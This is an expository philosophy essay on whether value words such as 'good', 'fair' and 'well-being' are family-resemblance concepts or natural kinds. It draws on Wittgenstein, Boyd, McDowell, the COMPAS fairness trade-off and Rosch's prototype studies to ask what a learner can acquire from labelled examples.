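# Learning value concepts that are family resemblances rather than single natural kinds

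## What is a family resemblance concept, and how does it differ from a natural kind?

People often teach a word by labelling examples. They label each case "good" or "not good", and a learner, such as a child or a computer program, looks for a rule that reproduces the labels and carries over to new cases. This works best when the word refers to one thing, but value words such as "good", "fair", "harm" and "well-being" may not. A person might call one evening good because it was restful and another good because she finished a hard piece of work, and both evenings get the same label. We can call each group of cases that are good for the same kind of reason a *sense* of the word. If the labels mix several senses, a learner can fit every label without finding a feature that the good cases share, because there may be no such feature.

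A *family resemblance concept* is one whose cases resemble one another in overlapping ways, though no feature belongs to all of them and to nothing else. Philosophers usually contrast it with a *natural kind*, such as gold, which is a grouping that exists in the world independently of our labels and supports reliable inference from some members to others. The difference matters to anyone who teaches by example, because a learner can study a few samples of gold to find out what else is true of gold, but it is much less clear what a learner given a few samples of "good" should study.

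### Definitions by necessary and sufficient conditions

The idea of family resemblance is a reply to the older classical theory of concepts, which holds that most concepts have definitions. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, present the stock example of "bachelor", which applies to something if and only if it is an unmarried man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, an analysis of a concept C lists conditions that are individually necessary (nothing is a C unless it meets each of them) and jointly sufficient (anything that meets all of them is a C). The list has to work for the word's whole *extension*, meaning everything, actual and possible, that the word correctly applies to, so a description that merely happens to fit every bachelor alive today is not enough.

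Much of the theory's appeal, according to Margolis and Laurence, is that the same parts explain learning, classification and reference. People learn a concept by assembling its parts and classify a thing by checking each part against it, and the word refers to whatever the parts are true of. The theory covers goodness and justice as well as bachelors. If it were right about goodness, learning from labels would work by elimination. The learner would start with every feature it can detect, drop any feature that some good case lacks, and after enough varied examples be left with something close to the definition.

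### Games

In sections 65 to 71 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that for some ordinary words, removing every feature that some cases lack would leave nothing. An imagined critic complains that Wittgenstein has discussed all sorts of uses of language without ever saying what they have in common. Wittgenstein admits this, denies that any one thing is common to them all, and uses the word "game" to explain how that can be.

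Wittgenstein's advice on whether all games have something in common is "don't think, but look!" Board games have a good deal in common with each other. Card games share some of those features, and ball games share fewer. There is no winning or losing when a child throws a ball at a wall and catches it, and no competition between players in patience. Chess and tennis require different sorts of skill. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has little else in common with the other games. Games are connected by a network of similarities that overlap and criss-cross, like the build, eye colour and gait that turn up in different members of a family. Wittgenstein also compares the concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap in it, although no fibre runs the whole length.

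Wittgenstein rejects the suggestion that what all games have in common is having this feature *or* that one *or* another. He says this is playing with words, like saying that the continuous overlapping of the fibres itself runs through the whole thread. He also doesn't think that lacking a definition means we lack knowledge. We explain what a game is by describing some games and adding that these "and similar things" are games, and we know no more about it ourselves. The examples don't stand in for a definition that the teacher can't put into words. The pupil is meant to go on using them in a certain way, and could misunderstand a definition too. A few sections later, Wittgenstein similarly asks what sort of examples we learned "good" from. How a pupil manages to go on correctly is partly a question for psychology, where prototype models (the learner stores an average of the examples) compete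 with exemplar models (the learner stores the examples themselves).

Hommen (2025), in *Family resemblance and the problem of universals*, points out that Wittgenstein accepted strictly defined concepts as well as loose ones like "game". "Number" is a family, but "cardinal number", one branch of it, has a rigorous definition. "Brother" may always apply only to male siblings. So anyone who thinks that a particular value word expresses a family resemblance concept has to show it for that word.

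### The cluster definition

A family resemblance concept can be defined exactly by a list of *n* features and a threshold *k*, where *k* is at least 1 and smaller than *n*. A case counts as a member if it has at least *k* of the *n* features. Because *k* is smaller than *n*, a case can lack any one feature and still qualify, so no feature is necessary. If *k* equalled *n*, every feature would be necessary, as in a classical definition.

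With four features A, B, C and D and a "three of four" rule, sixteen combinations are possible and five of them qualify. One is the case that has everything. The other four look like this:

| Member | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Each member in the table lacks a feature that the other three have. Any two members share exactly two features, and no feature appears in all four. A learner who looks for a common feature by elimination rules out D after seeing member 1, C after seeing member 2, and so on until no features are left. The British philosopher Renford Bambrough made the same point in 1960 with five objects and five features, each object lacking a different feature. Hommen reproduces his example.

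The cluster definition is tidier than what Wittgenstein described. "Has at least three of A, B, C and D" is itself a necessary and sufficient condition, though a peculiar one, and it presupposes a fixed list of features. In real families, the features can change gradually from one case to the next. Suppose the first case has features ABCD, the next BCDE, then CDEF, DEFG and EFGH. Each case shares three features with the next, but the first and last share none, and a sixth case could bring in a feature that nobody had thought to list. The cluster definition is best read as a simple model that keeps the central property, that no single feature is required, but leaves out the open-endedness.

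The open-endedness causes a difficulty that critics of Bambrough call the problem of wide-open texture. Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so we need a way to tell which resemblances count. Poker and stock trading both involve real money, and Monopoly doesn't, but that does not make stock trading a game. Counting similarities doesn't settle the question either, since a thing might share only one feature with only one other game and still plainly be a game. Bambrough's answer was that what games have in common is that they are games, which at least one critic found true but useless. Hommen defends a version of this answer. On Hommen's reading, Wittgenstein thought that people can see a resemblance directly, as they can see that two strangers are related without being able to say how they know. That may well describe people who can already recognize members of the family,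 but it is little help to a learner who has only a table of features and a column of labels, so the objection still applies to that learner.

### Natural kinds

Natural kinds are supposed to avoid this difficulty, because the similarities that matter depend on the world and not on the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world and not human interests and actions. All samples of zinc form such a group, while Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar do not. "Culinary vegetables" falls somewhere in between, since the grouping isn't arbitrary but exists because of cooks. Philosophers have proposed further tests, such as that kinds should figure in laws of nature and form a hierarchy, but they disagree about several of these.

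A natural kind should permit inductive inference, and this is the test most relevant to learning. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts "water", "dog" and "hurricane" with "round and green things". Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls are all round and green, but you can't infer anything else they share from that. If you know that something is a dog, you can predict a great deal about it beyond the properties used to classify it as a dog.

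How a word is defined doesn't determine how much we can infer from it. "Unmarried man" is the textbook case of a conventional definition, but Khalidi notes that unmarried men in many societies differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. A single well-established word can also cover more than one kind. "Jade," for example, names two distinct minerals. Some philosophers say that "memory" likewise covers both episodic memory (of events) and semantic memory (of facts), each of which may be a kind though memory as a whole is not.

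### Boyd's clusters and Hacking's objection

Natural kinds can lack classical definitions too, so the lack of one doesn't distinguish family resemblances from natural kinds. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, the American philosopher Richard Boyd (1991) argued that many kinds that matter to science are *homeostatic property clusters*. Such a kind consists of a set of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that make them do so. ("Homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes processes that keep a body in a steady state.) No one property is required. Which properties and mechanisms count, and how much, is a matter for scientific discovery rather than for speakers to decide.

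Boyd's main example is the biological species. Its members share features of anatomy, physiology and behaviour, but imperfectly, and a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. In sexually reproducing species, interbreeding helps to keep the features together. Some populations will not be clearly inside or outside the species. Boyd thinks a definition should allow for this, because new species arise through intermediate populations and a sharp boundary would misdescribe evolution. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) had already proposed that moral goodness is a cluster of this sort.

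A species can have the same form as the table above, but the features go together for a different reason. Suppose that A, B, C and D occur independently of one another, each in half of all cases, and that people have decided to use a word for anything with at least three of the four. If you observe A, B and C in a new case, the word applies, but the chance of D is still one half. If you are told only that the word applies, the chance of D is four in five, because four of the five qualifying combinations include it. That higher chance comes from the definition, not from any connection between the features, and you learn nothing about some further property E. Suppose instead that a mechanism tends to produce all four features together, along with E. Observing A, B and C then makes both D and E likely, even though E played no part in the labelling.

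Boyd and his followers therefore claim that the mechanism is what justifies inference to new cases. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, explains the reasoning with an example from Christopher Peacocke. In it, a roulette wheel lands on red a hundred times in a row, and someone has watched the first fifty spins. If she knows that the wheel is fair, she is not justified in predicting red on the fifty-first, even though red will come up. To be justified, she needs a reason to think that something makes the wheel land on red.

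Slater thinks the *stability* of a cluster is what supports inference, however it comes about, and does not accept that a mechanism must be behind it. Having a mechanism is not enough, since a thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism but won't keep a guest room warm if the wiring is bad. A mechanism may not be necessary either. An up quark's charge, spin and mass always go together, though none of them derives from the others, and perhaps only a basic law explains this. This correction seems right, and it preserves the contrast with an arbitrary cluster, because a mechanism is still one good reason, though not the only possible one, to expect that properties which have gone together will continue to do so.

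The philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished the two ideas most firmly. In *On Boyd* (1991), he called Boyd's homeostatic property clusters the best recent contribution to the theory of natural kinds, but denied that they have anything to do with family resemblance. He wrote that Wittgenstein had deliberately *opposed* family resemblance words to words such as the names of species. Hacking conjectured that, for a great many family resemblance nouns, objects are grouped together through social factors. He conceded, however, that there are so many different types of family resemblance that he could have "no serious objection" to including Boyd's clusters among them. Part of the dispute is therefore over a name. The rest is over what holds a given cluster together, which nobody can tell from a list of labelled members, since the four rows of the table could describe either a species or a grouping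 chosen by a committee.

### Vagueness and ambiguity

Family resemblance is different from vagueness, which is the lack of a clear border. "Tall" is vague, but it depends on only one feature, height. The three-of-four rule defines a family with a sharp border. "Game" is both a family and vague, with what Wittgenstein calls "blurred edges". The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area and held that an area without clear boundaries is not an area at all. Wittgenstein replies that we can point, say "Stand roughly there", and be understood. Boyd's species have blurred edges too, so a blurred edge does not show that a grouping is unnatural, unless one insists, as some philosophers do, that all kinds be as distinct as chlorine and argon, which have seventeen and eighteen protons with nothing in between. Drawing a line, at 180 centimetres for example, makes a vague word like "tall"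 precise, but drawing a line around a family leaves as many different ways of belonging to it as before.

A family resemblance concept also differs from an ambiguous word. "Bank" means the side of a river and also a place that keeps money, and the two meanings have no similarities that would explain why they share a word. Learning the second meaning is in effect learning a second word, whereas someone who knows chess and then hears that patience is a game learns more about a word she already had. The distinction is one of degree, though. The less the parts of a family overlap, the closer it comes to being two words with one spelling. In *Philosophical Investigations*, someone says "Shew the children a game", then finds that the children have been learning to gamble with dice and protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. He was using the word in its ordinary meaning but had only some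 games in mind.

### A life that goes well

A small example shows what this does to a learner. The phrase to be learned is "a life that goes well". A rater looks at a number of lives and records two features of each, contentment (*x*) and achievement (*y*), where 0 means none. The lives come in three groups of equal size:

| Lives | Contentment *x* | Achievement *y* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 4 | 0 | good |
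| Accomplished | 0 | 4 | good |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | not good |

Neither contentment nor achievement is required for the label "good", because the accomplished lives have no contentment and the contented lives have no achievement. This is the smallest case of the cluster definition, in which a life needs only one of two features. It lies towards the "bank" end of the range, since the two senses of a good life overlap less than most games do.

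The labels don't indicate whether a life at (2,2), with some contentment and some achievement, is better or worse than the lives labelled good. One rater may rank it above both extremes because it is balanced, while another may rank it below them because it has too little of either good. These two raters would still agree on the label for every life in the table.

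## Are value words such as "good", "fair" and "well-being" family resemblances?

Two raters who agree on every life in the table can still disagree about the life at (2,2). Whether one of them must be wrong depends on what "a life that goes well" refers to. Both kinds of good life may share a property that the rater never recorded. Contentment and achievement may instead belong to a cluster of properties that occur together because of something in human nature. Or the good lives may have nothing in common except that they are good. Philosophers have defended all of these views, mostly about "good" and "right". Much of the argument is about learning, because the views differ on what someone who has seen some of the cases needs in order to recognize the rest.

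### One hidden property

Hedonists about well-being hold that a life goes well for the person who lives it to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If they are right, "well-being" is not a family resemblance concept, however varied good lives look. A hedonist can accept every label in the table. The accomplished lives score 0 for contentment, but contentment is only one sort of pleasure, and people who do hard work often enjoy it. Suppose that total pleasure, *z*, is 4 in the contented lives, 4 in the accomplished lives and 0 in the others. A single threshold on *z* then reproduces all the labels, and there seemed to be two senses only because nobody had measured *z*. Anyone who calls a word a family resemblance faces this difficulty, because the cases may share a feature that isn't on their list.

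The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like. A person floating in a tank would believe she was writing a great novel, and would enjoy it. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want to write the novel, not just enjoy seeming to. Hedonists answer that people may refuse for other reasons, such as distrust of the machine or attachment to their current lives.

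It is also unclear what pleasures have in common. A hot bath doesn't feel much like finishing a proof. Some hedonists say the common property is that the person having the pleasure likes it, which may well be true. But that is an attitude people take to very different experiences, so a learner who looks for a shared sensation will not find it. If pleasures have nothing in common, defining "well-being" as pleasure only replaces one family resemblance with another.

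### Boyd's cluster of human goods

Unlike hedonists, Boyd accepts that there are many different human goods. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* he starts from human needs: physical and medical needs, and probably also needs for love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, artistic and intellectual expression, and recreation. He counts whatever satisfies an important need as a human good, and treats the question of which needs there are as empirical. These goods tend to occur together, partly because they support one another, at least "when present in balance or moderation", and partly because social arrangements such as mutual respect, political democracy and access to education help to keep them together. Boyd identifies moral goodness with this cluster of goods and the mechanisms that unify it. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it tends to bring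 about the goods or to sustain the mechanisms.

Goods can still compete, and Boyd compares the problem to designing a car. Economy, performance, handling, comfort and durability conflict if an engineer pushes any of them too far, but a car can have a moderate amount of each. Good engineers stay within these limits and also invent things that move them, so that a later car can have more of everything. Boyd thinks moral practice works the same way, and that people find out where the limits are partly by political and social experiment. For example, nobody could have understood what democracy contributes to the other goods before the first limited democracies existed.

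Boyd also models goodness on health. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) explains, nobody sees health directly. Rosy cheeks are a sign of it, but healthy people can lack them and unhealthy people can have them. We know about health through its causes, such as food and the absence of disease, and its effects, such as energy and long life. The Cornell realists, a group including Boyd who worked or studied at Cornell University in the 1980s, hold that we can learn about goodness in the same way.

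Boyd also expects some comparisons to have no answer. There may be no fact about which of two people is healthier, even for someone who knows all of medicine, and a stricter definition would only force doctors to treat differences that explain nothing as important. Comparing the life at (2,2) with the extremes could be a case like this. Still, Boyd's remarks about balance give some support to the rater who ranks it above them, since moderate contentment and moderate achievement may sustain each other, while achievement without any contentment has nothing to sustain it in this way.

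This makes the view testable in principle. In the table, contentment and achievement never occur together. If a large, representative survey of real lives showed the same pattern, it would count against the claim that the two support each other. Boyd doesn't claim to have done such a survey. He offers the account as a worked example of how moral realism (the view that moral facts exist independently of our opinions) could be true, and admits that it rests on optimistic claims about human potential.

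### Moral Twin Earth

Even if the goods do cluster, something has to make the word "good" refer to that cluster rather than another. Boyd's answer is causal. People have procedures for recognizing easy cases, pass on beliefs, and defer to those who know more. If, over time, these practices tend to make what people say using a word approximately true of a certain kind, then the word refers to that kind, which Boyd says *regulates* the word's use. People can therefore hold different definitions and still be talking about the same thing, as they talked about water before anyone knew that it was H₂O. This would help a learner, because a set of labels could contain a fair number of mistakes and still point to the right kind.

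Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this answer in a series of papers in the early 1990s. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the rivers is a different substance, XYZ. People there call it "water", but most readers judge that their word means something different from ours. On *Moral* Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" to praise, blame and guide action, just as we do. But suppose that properties to do with the consequences of actions regulate our use of these words, while properties to do with duty regulate theirs. On Boyd's theory, the two populations mean different things by "good", so they only appear to disagree about what is good. Most readers judge that the disagreement is real. Horgan and Timmons conclude that whatever regulates the use of a moral word does not fix what it refers to.

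The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the story need not be fictional, because different properties seem to regulate moral words in different human societies. It also explains that the objection, if it succeeds, would undermine Cornell realists' plan to discover what goodness is by investigating what regulates our use of "good". They would then need some other way to tell which natural facts are the moral ones.

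Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, replies that nobody should trust intuitions about such a complicated case. Putnam changed only the molecular structure of water, whereas Horgan and Timmons change many properties at once, in a matter that readers care about deeply. They also describe the case in terms taken from the theory they are testing, and assume that a single property regulates each moral word, although Boyd said that a cluster of properties does. Geirsson's own intuition is that the two populations refer to different properties but can still disagree morally. That seems possible, since people can oppose each other over what to do without sharing a concept.

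Geirsson does not think this saves Boyd. Suppose explorers find animals that look just like tigers but turn out to be reptiles. Their appearance would regulate our use of "tiger" as much as the appearance of real tigers does, so Boyd's theory would wrongly count them as tigers. Boyd can answer that science decides which properties define the kind. Geirsson replies that, on Boyd's theory, reference depends on the properties that regulate our use, and those may be superficial. A learner that has only labelled examples faces a similar problem, because it will apply the label to anything that imitates the examples well enough.

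Another reply, from Bloomfield's *The Rules of "Goodness"* (2003), is that "healthiness" is a better model for "goodness" than "water" is. What is healthy for a human may be unhealthy for a cat, but nobody infers from this that there are no facts about health. If we met the people of Moral Twin Earth, we should therefore ask whether some difference between them and us explains why our moralities differ. If it does, perhaps nobody has made a mistake, but otherwise at least one side is wrong.

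Bloomfield also notes that English speakers use "good" in several ways. They call a person or a life good. They also say that an act is good *for* someone, because of its effects, and that it was good *of* someone to do it, because of the motive. Bloomfield doubts that these uses reduce to one. If he is right, the properties that Horgan and Timmons placed on separate planets both regulate how the same speakers use "good", and a set of labels from ordinary speakers will mix them.

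David Brink, another of the Cornell realists, proposes that moral words refer to whatever properties people need in order to justify characters, actions and institutions to one another. Two populations could then be talking about the same thing even if different properties now guide how they use the words. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) raises the objection that this commits Brink to anti-realism about truth, which a moral realist would presumably want to avoid.

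### Shapelessness

Hedonists think that good lives have pleasure in common, which can be described without value words. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), the philosopher John McDowell questioned whether the things a value word applies to must share any feature that can be described this way. Most philosophers accept that the evaluative *supervenes* on the non-evaluative, so two acts cannot differ in how cruel they are unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. McDowell observed that, however many cruel acts you described in non-evaluative terms, there might still be no way to group just these acts together in those terms. Someone who wanted to apply "cruel" to new cases would then have to understand what cruelty is.

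Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes the examples that persuade people of this. In Margaret Little's, kicking a dog, joking at a sensitive person's expense and forgetting a party invitation might all be cruel, though the pain of a spinal tap is not. In Simon Kirchin's, a child badly wants some chocolate. Not sharing it with her may be cruel, but it may be kind if you are worried about her teeth, and sharing may be kinder after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. The list of such details has no obvious end. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that McDowell's remarks concern evaluation in general, not only specific words such as "cruel" and "tactful", so they should cover "good" as well.

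The thesis that came out of this passage, *shapelessness*, is easy to confuse with a weaker claim about meaning. Hedonists can agree that "good" doesn't *mean* "pleasant" and still maintain that all and only good things are pleasant. Defenders of shapelessness deny that any such match exists, even one too complicated for our language to express. They think that even someone who knew exactly which things are good couldn't find one. Cornell realists can accept this, because they hold only that goodness is a natural property. As Väyrynen points out, following the Cornell realist Nicholas Sturgeon, a property can be natural even if only value words describe it.

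Väyrynen also finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell says only that he is removing a prejudice against it, and Kirchin concludes only that, for all we know, it is true. The chocolate example doesn't settle the matter either. Our verdict changes as we hear more, but it would also change if it followed a long, definite pattern and we were hearing about that pattern one piece at a time.

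Shapelessness is also a stronger claim than family resemblance. "Has at least three of A, B, C and D" picks out a family without using any value words, and so does "has contentment or achievement". A value word could therefore be a family resemblance and still have a shape. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, nevertheless argues from family resemblance to shapelessness. Tsu's argument is that if right actions are like games and have nothing in common except being right, then they have no natural property in common. This works only if "this feature or that one" does not count as something in common.

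### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think that it does count. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), their reply to philosophers who doubt that there are moral principles, opens with an example of how much our moral judgments depend on description. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and change our minds. Later still we learn that many more lives were lost as a result, and change them back. Their argument from learning, as Tsu reports it, has these steps:

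1. People have finite minds and learn a moral word from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply the word correctly to cases that they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that they have latched onto something which the cases have in common, even if it is very complex or takes the form "this or that or the other".
4. Moral words apply to things because of how those things are in other respects, so this common element must be descriptive.
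5. Moral words therefore have a descriptive shape.

They add that if the cases had no pattern, it would be incredible that people applied the same word to them so consistently.

Tsu has several replies. The first, from Jay Garfield, is that people can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, yet nobody has stated one even for "game". This is not very persuasive, since people recognize faces and grammatical sentences without being able to state how. The second is that learners may rely on prototypical properties, which only the typical members of a category have. People identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one, which is hard to explain if they check both for the same common feature. The third is that learners may acquire defaults, such as "birds fly", and learn when to set them aside. Tsu adds that people apply "jade" quite consistently, although it covers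 two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

These replies count against a feature that all the cases share, but much less against a pattern. Whether an animal resembles a robin is a descriptive question, so a learner who judges by resemblance to robins has learned something descriptive. A person can also learn and use the category "jadeite or nephrite". Tsu calls this a trivial sort of commonality that nobody was interested in denying. That is a fair objection if the goal is a moral principle, but the category is enough for sorting stones.

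Tsu's last reply comes from McDowell and is harder to answer. It holds that people can extend a moral word because they share a way of life, including a sense of what matters and which things are alike. Tsu's example is a grown man who dances in colourful clothes in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, but a foreigner could watch the performance several times and notice everything the performances have in common without seeing why anyone would call it piety. The foreigner would therefore not know what else to call filial piety.

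Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem to be right that anyone who sorts cases by responding to their descriptions is following *some* pattern in the descriptions, since otherwise the sorting would be random. But the pattern may be too complex to learn from examples alone, without the concerns that lead people to group those cases together. It may also be incorrect, because a whole community can consistently misapply a word. Their argument starts from how competent people apply a word, whereas shapelessness is a thesis about what the word correctly applies to.

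### Guarini's networks

Jonathan Dancy, probably the best-known critic of moral principles, responded to this challenge by suggesting that artificial neural networks might show how one can learn right from wrong without rules. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried this idea with very small networks. His Moral Case Classifier takes in a case one phrase at a time. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with one of six motives and one of eight consequences. The network has 24 internal ("hidden") units and one output, which Guarini trained towards 1 for permissible actions and −1 for impermissible ones. He trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

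Guarini wanted the network to classify killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, and letting someone die for the same reason as permissible. He trained it on four cases of each sort, and it then gave the intended answer on all 33 test cases of each sort. He also tested it on fragments that were not in the training set. It classified "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. When he replaced the action with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. The network appears to have learned to count killing against an action and freedom from a burden in its favour, although nobody had given it either rule.

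The hidden units separated the cases less clearly than the outputs did. Guarini treated each case's 24 hidden-unit values as a point in a space and measured which cases lay close together. One case of killing to escape a burden lay nearer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network classified it as impermissible. He attributes this to the escape outweighing the killing at the hidden layer, with the last set of connections reversing the balance. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, a companion paper, uses similar networks to question Dancy's own position. It argues that similarity between moral cases comes in degrees, which is easier to understand if particular features count for or against an action than if each case is an indivisible whole.

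So a learner can acquire a moral pattern without anyone stating it. But the experiment is a weak test of shapelessness, because Guarini chose a vocabulary that included revenge, self-defence and the suffering of innocents. Much of moral judgment is noticing that an act is one of revenge or that a victim is innocent, and "innocent" is arguably already a value word. McDowell's outsider has to begin with descriptions that don't already include these judgments.

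### Horses and pain

Väyrynen instead asks whether shapelessness would tell us anything about value even if it were true. It is hard to say which things are painful without using the idea of pain, and "horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define as well. Biologists' terms for the structures of the body may be another case, because a structure can keep its role in development while the genes and molecules underneath it change. If "cruel" is hard to define in other terms, so are many other words, most of which have nothing to do with value. According to Väyrynen, the examples of cruelty show only that one can't capture what is cruel in terms that leave cruelty out.

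A follower of McDowell could accept all this and say that every practice is like ethics. McDowell argued that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire through teaching. Väyrynen answers that the thesis would then have no special consequences for ethics, just as observing that pains have no common physical feature doesn't settle the main disputes about the mind.

This is encouraging for machine learning up to a point. Nobody can define "horse" in terms of coloured dots, yet image classifiers trained on labelled photographs recognize horses very well. But we can check whether an animal is a horse without relying on how people label photographs, and we may have no such independent check for cruelty. If a classifier labels a zebra as a horse, a zoologist can correct it by looking at anatomy and ancestry. The obvious way to correct a classifier's mistake about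 cruelty is to ask somebody whether the act was cruel. There are further facts to look at only if something like Boyd's account is true.

### How to defend a cluster

Few philosophers have tried to establish in detail that a particular value word is a cluster concept, but Berys Gaut's work on the word "art" offers a model. *"Art" as a Cluster Concept* (2000) lists ten criteria, including beauty, expression of emotion, intellectual challenge, originality, skill and belonging to an established art form. Gaut claims that an object which meets all ten is art, that meeting some smaller selections is also enough, that no single criterion is necessary, and that an object must meet at least some of them. To defend such a list, one looks for a work of art that fails each criterion, then checks that meeting the criterion still counts in favour of calling an object art. For example, Marcel Duchamp's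 urinal took little skill to make, but skill is still a reason to call something art.

Critics reply that a finite list of sufficient combinations is just a long definition, much as Wittgenstein's imagined opponent says that games share a disjunction of properties. They also object that "belonging to an established art form" uses the idea of art to explain art. The more serious complaint is that Gaut must explain why these ten criteria belong on the list and others do not, especially if the list may grow.

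One could defend a cluster account of well-being in the same way, with pleasure, achievement, friendship, health and knowledge on the list. A hermit may live well without friends, and a sick person without health, though both goods still count in favour of a life. This is plausible, but here too, going through the list does not settle why these goods belong together. Boyd would say that they support one another. McDowell might say that one sees why they belong together only by caring about such things. A hedonist would say that they all tend to produce pleasure, in which case the cluster is a list of causes and well-being has a single nature after all.

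### When senses of "fair" conflict

Some objects meet all ten of Gaut's criteria, just as one combination in the three-of-four example has every feature. But some of the things people mean by "fair" cannot all be true of the same decision.

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants, and the journalists called this biased. The company that sold the program answered that a high rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Each side relied on a different ordinary idea of fairness. For the journalists, people who would not reoffend should not be wrongly rated high-risk more often in one group than in another. For the company, a high rating should indicate the same likelihood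 of reoffending whichever group the defendant belongs to.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why the program could not easily have satisfied both. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let *v* be the precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The program correctly flags *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, and these fall on the 1 − *p* of the group who do not reoffend. Therefore:

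false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, only the term with *p* can differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, and do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
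| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Suppose someone adjusts the program so that it wrongly flags 20% of non-reoffenders in group B as well, which is 160 people. Both error rates are now equal across the groups, but only half of the flagged people in group B reoffend, compared with 80% in group A. If the base rates differ and the program correctly flags any reoffenders, it can have equal precision and equal error rates across the groups only if it never flags anyone wrongly.

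Neither of these criteria looks like a mistake about what "fair" means, and people have a reason to object to a program that violates either one. "Fair" is therefore a better candidate for a word with several senses than "well-being", where a single underlying property remains a serious possibility. The arithmetic doesn't rule out that only one of the criteria is real fairness.

Boyd's comparison with car design suggests that a better program can shrink the conflict. If its precision were 95% and its miss rate 5% for both groups, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. The gap would fall from 15 percentage points to less than 4, though one rate would still be four times the other. Changing that ratio while keeping precision and miss rates equal would require bringing the base rates closer together, which is a task for social policy rather than the program.

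### What a learner could acquire

If hedonists are right, a learner who can measure pleasure needs only a few examples to learn what well-being is. A learner who can measure only contentment and achievement will probably learn that either one is enough for well-being. It will then wrongly conclude that a person who achieves a great deal but hates every minute of it is doing well.

On Boyd's view, labels mainly point the learner towards the right cluster. The learner can then study how people's lives go, find out which goods sustain one another, correct some of its original labels, and recognize goods such as friendship that nobody had labelled. This works only if the cluster exists, and people also dispute whether "human values" as a whole form one.

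Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument implies that a learner that can represent the pattern could learn a value concept from descriptions and labels, even if it cares about nothing. They don't say how many examples it would need. McDowell's position suggests that a learner without the relevant concerns could match every verdict so far and still get the next unfamiliar case wrong, and that more examples might not fix this.

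If a value word is a family of senses with no deeper unity, a learner can acquire the senses its examples cover, but those examples won't teach it how to rank the life at (2,2) or reveal any third way for a life to go well. With "fair", this gap could go unnoticed for a long time. If all the examples come from groups with equal base rates, programs can satisfy both criteria at once, and raters who care about different criteria may give identical labels. The learner could reproduce those labels perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between the criteria for groups whose base rates differ.

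## How do people learn categories whose members share no single feature?

One reply to Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument from learning was that people may judge new cases by their resemblance to typical ones. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1960s, though mostly with furniture, shapes and cartoon animals rather than values. Their experiments leave little doubt that people can learn a category whose members have no feature in common. It is less clear whether people store an average of the examples, the examples themselves, or a few clusters. Learners that store different things can agree on every labelled life in our table and still disagree about the life at (2,2).

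### Counting resemblances

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, made Wittgenstein's remarks about games measurable. They chose 20 members of each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), from obvious ones such as "chair" to doubtful ones such as "telephone". Then 400 students each listed the attributes of six items, with a minute and a half per item, so that 20 students described every item. Two judges removed plainly false attributes. When an attribute listed for one item was plainly true of another, they credited the other item with it too.

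Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a weight from 1 to 20, equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. An item with just three attributes, found in 15, 10 and 2 of the category's 20 items, would score 27. An item scores highly when many of its attributes are common in the category, and it doesn't need any particular one of them.

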